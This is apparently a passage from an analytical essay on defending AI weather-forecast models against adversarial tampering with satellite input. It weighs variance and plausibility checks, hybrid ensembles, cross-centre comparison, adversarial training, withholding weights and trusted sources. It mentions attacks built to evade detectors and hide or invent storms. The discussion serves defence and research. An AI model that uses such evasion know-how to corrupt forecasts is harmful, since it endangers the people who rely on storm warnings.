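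Imgrund and colleagues object that such checks target natural faults and would miss changes designed to look like noise. They support this with their variance test, which caught at most 3.1% of their attacks. But that test examined the finished grid, where the attack added only 0.5% to the variance. In the thermometer example, the same attack adds between 2% and 980% to the variance of the tampered instrument's departures. Ordinary changes in the weather could easily mask a rise of 2%, though probably not one of 39%. The low detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a centre that watches each instrument separately would detect such attacks, and nobody has measured that.

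Mahendran and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's input. They suggest testing whether the day's values are distributed as usual and checking whether they are physically plausible, both across the globe and at single stations compared with their surroundings. The distribution tests would probably add little, since tiny changes scattered over the globe barely alter the overall distribution. Plausibility checks look more useful, because several published attacks disturbed the physical links between variables. The white paper acknowledges that some attacks could pass all of these checks. FABLE, for example, evaded a detector that caught every input from four cruder methods. Even so, each check reduces the number of patterns an attacker can use.

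Someone also has to suspect tampering when an alarm goes off. In the Colorado rain-gauge fraud, weather service staff noticed the false readings but did not suspect tampering. Scientists who investigate a satellite's odd readings will usually be right to assume that the instrument is ageing.

### Comparing forecasts

An ensemble from a single AI model is weak protection because its members share their weights, or most of their training, and start from nearly the same weather. The GenCast attack was built to work regardless of the random noise each member used.

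Mixing different models should help more. Mahendran and colleagues argue that the attacker then has to find one change that fools most of the models, and that no such change may exist within the limits of ordinary noise. A partly successful attack could make the forecasts differ widely, which would warn users not to rely on them.

NOAA's hybrid ensemble gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose all 62 members would show a real hurricane, and an attack removes it from only the 31 AI members. The ensemble still gives the hurricane a 50% chance, so anyone who prepares when the chance reaches 5% will still prepare. The hybrid helps much less against an invented hurricane, because an attack that adds one to all 31 AI members also gives it a 50% chance.

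This protection could weaken if the AI members fail together, which may happen because NOAA's developers are still trying to make them produce a wider range of outcomes, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The physics-based members could also be wrong if they start from the same altered data. Changes computed on the AI model FuXi pushed a typhoon forecast equally far off course in a physics-based model, although those changes were much larger than the ones in the GenCast attack.

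Running a physics-based model only to confirm forecasts of extreme weather would take less computing, but it would miss storms that an attack had hidden from the AI forecast. ECMWF and NOAA both run their physics-based models around the clock today, so they can compare every AI forecast with a physics-based one, including when the AI forecast shows calm weather.

Imgrund and colleagues raise another objection to such comparisons, which is harder to answer. When two models disagree, the AI model may be right. In early October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted a track toward the western Florida Panhandle. The hurricane came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. A forecaster who remembers Isaias will be inclined to believe the AI model next time, and an attacker who had altered its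 input would benefit from that trust. A disagreement gives forecasters a reason to look more closely at the data, but they can't tell from it which forecast is false.

Comparing centres may be more informative than comparing models within one centre. Germany and Canada now run their own AI models, as NOAA does. Centres that make their own analyses weight the same satellite readings differently, so a pattern designed for ECMWF's grid would probably be distorted in another centre's analysis. If a storm disappeared from one centre's forecast and the two centres' analyses differed unusually in the same place, that would be a better clue to an attack than the missing storm alone.

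### Changing the model

Adversarial training made a model of German wind power much harder to fool but somewhat less accurate. The method suits weather models less well than image-recognition models. A picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after a sticker is added, so the right answer is known. But a slightly different atmosphere can produce a storm instead of a calm day, so a model trained to ignore small differences would miss some real storms.

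Mahendran and colleagues therefore advise such training only where a small change has a large effect that it should not have. Finding those cases requires correct answers to compare against. A physics-based model could supply them by running from the altered grid, as in the test proposed for Cyclone Amphan, but a full training set would need a great many of these runs. Imgrund and colleagues also expect adversarial training to be too expensive for leading models, or to make them lose their lead in accuracy. They make the more modest recommendation that developers attack each new model before release and report how much noise a successful attack requires. This might force attackers to make changes large enough for ordinary checks to detect, though it wouldn't prevent an attack.

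Withholding the weights would make the gradient harder to obtain. The white paper describes this as a trade-off, because openness also lets outsiders find errors, and outsiders discovered the weaknesses in GenCast and FourCastNet. Copies of the current AIFS are already in circulation, though, and an attacker could use them as stand-ins for a secret successor. Mahendran and colleagues don't consider open weights a serious problem in themselves, since an attacker would usually still have to break into something to use them.

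### Trusting the sources

A service could instead use only data from operators it trusts. Imgrund and colleagues propose this for military and space operations, and accept that forecasts might get worse. For a general forecast service, the loss could be severe. Among the weather satellites that contribute to the world's forecasts, they count 49 run by US agencies, 14 by European agencies and 3 by Chinese agencies. A European centre that relied on European satellites alone would give up most of its satellite data every day to guard against an attack that may never happen. Attackers could also break into a trusted operator's systems without the operator knowing.

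A less drastic option would be to keep using all the data but run a second analysis without one operator's satellites. If the forecast showed a hurricane turning away from a city only when that operator's readings were included, forecasters would know to check those readings. This would take another full assimilation run for each operator, so a centre might reserve it for dangerous storms. It would also raise false alarms, because good data from any satellite can change a forecast.

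Ordinary computer security has fewer drawbacks. The white paper calls for controlled access, encrypted processing of satellite data and protection of the supercomputers, and describes how ECMWF divides its network into zones to monitor the traffic between them. These measures make it harder for an outsider to alter data on the way to the model, but they do not protect against a government that falsifies its own satellite's readings, because the false data would arrive through the proper channel.

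### Delay, or deploy and monitor

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. When their paper appeared in April 2025, ECMWF had already been running its AI model, the AIFS, in operation for two months. NOAA and the National Hurricane Center have since adopted AI models too.

Mahendran and colleagues are less worried. They work for the technology company Eviden and wrote their white paper for Destination Earth, an EU programme, run partly by ECMWF, that builds detailed simulations of the planet. They know of no real attack and think one would take great expertise and sustained effort. Their worst case, which they call very unlikely, is that a hostile state tampers with satellite data and causes a forecast to miss a disaster. They recommend continuous monitoring, human oversight, voluntary codes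 of conduct and red-teaming, in which a friendly team tries to break the system before an enemy does. They also want services to talk openly about security, because even the possibility of an attack could make the public lose trust in a forecast.

Both groups doubt that detection or adversarial training would be enough, and both stress the integrity of the data. They disagree about whether to use AI forecasts in the meantime.

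The absence of known attacks is weak support for the white paper. AI models have been in operational use only since 2025, and a successful attack could pass for an ordinary bad forecast. But delay can also do harm. Without the AI forecast for Isaias, people in the Florida Panhandle might have had less warning. Delay wouldn't make the data safer either, since physics-based models start from the same measurements. As long as a service runs both kinds of model and makes its analysis with a physics-based one, deploying and monitoring seems the better choice. The case for delay would be much stronger if a service planned to retire its physics-based model or forecast straight from measurements, because it would lose both the physics-based forecast to compare against and the analysis that filters the measurements.

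Red-teaming could also settle the biggest unknown, which is how much of the false storm would remain in the forecast after assimilation. ECMWF has the stored readings, the assimilation system and the AIFS, so a team there could alter one satellite's past readings, run the assimilation again on an isolated system, and check the resulting AIFS forecast.
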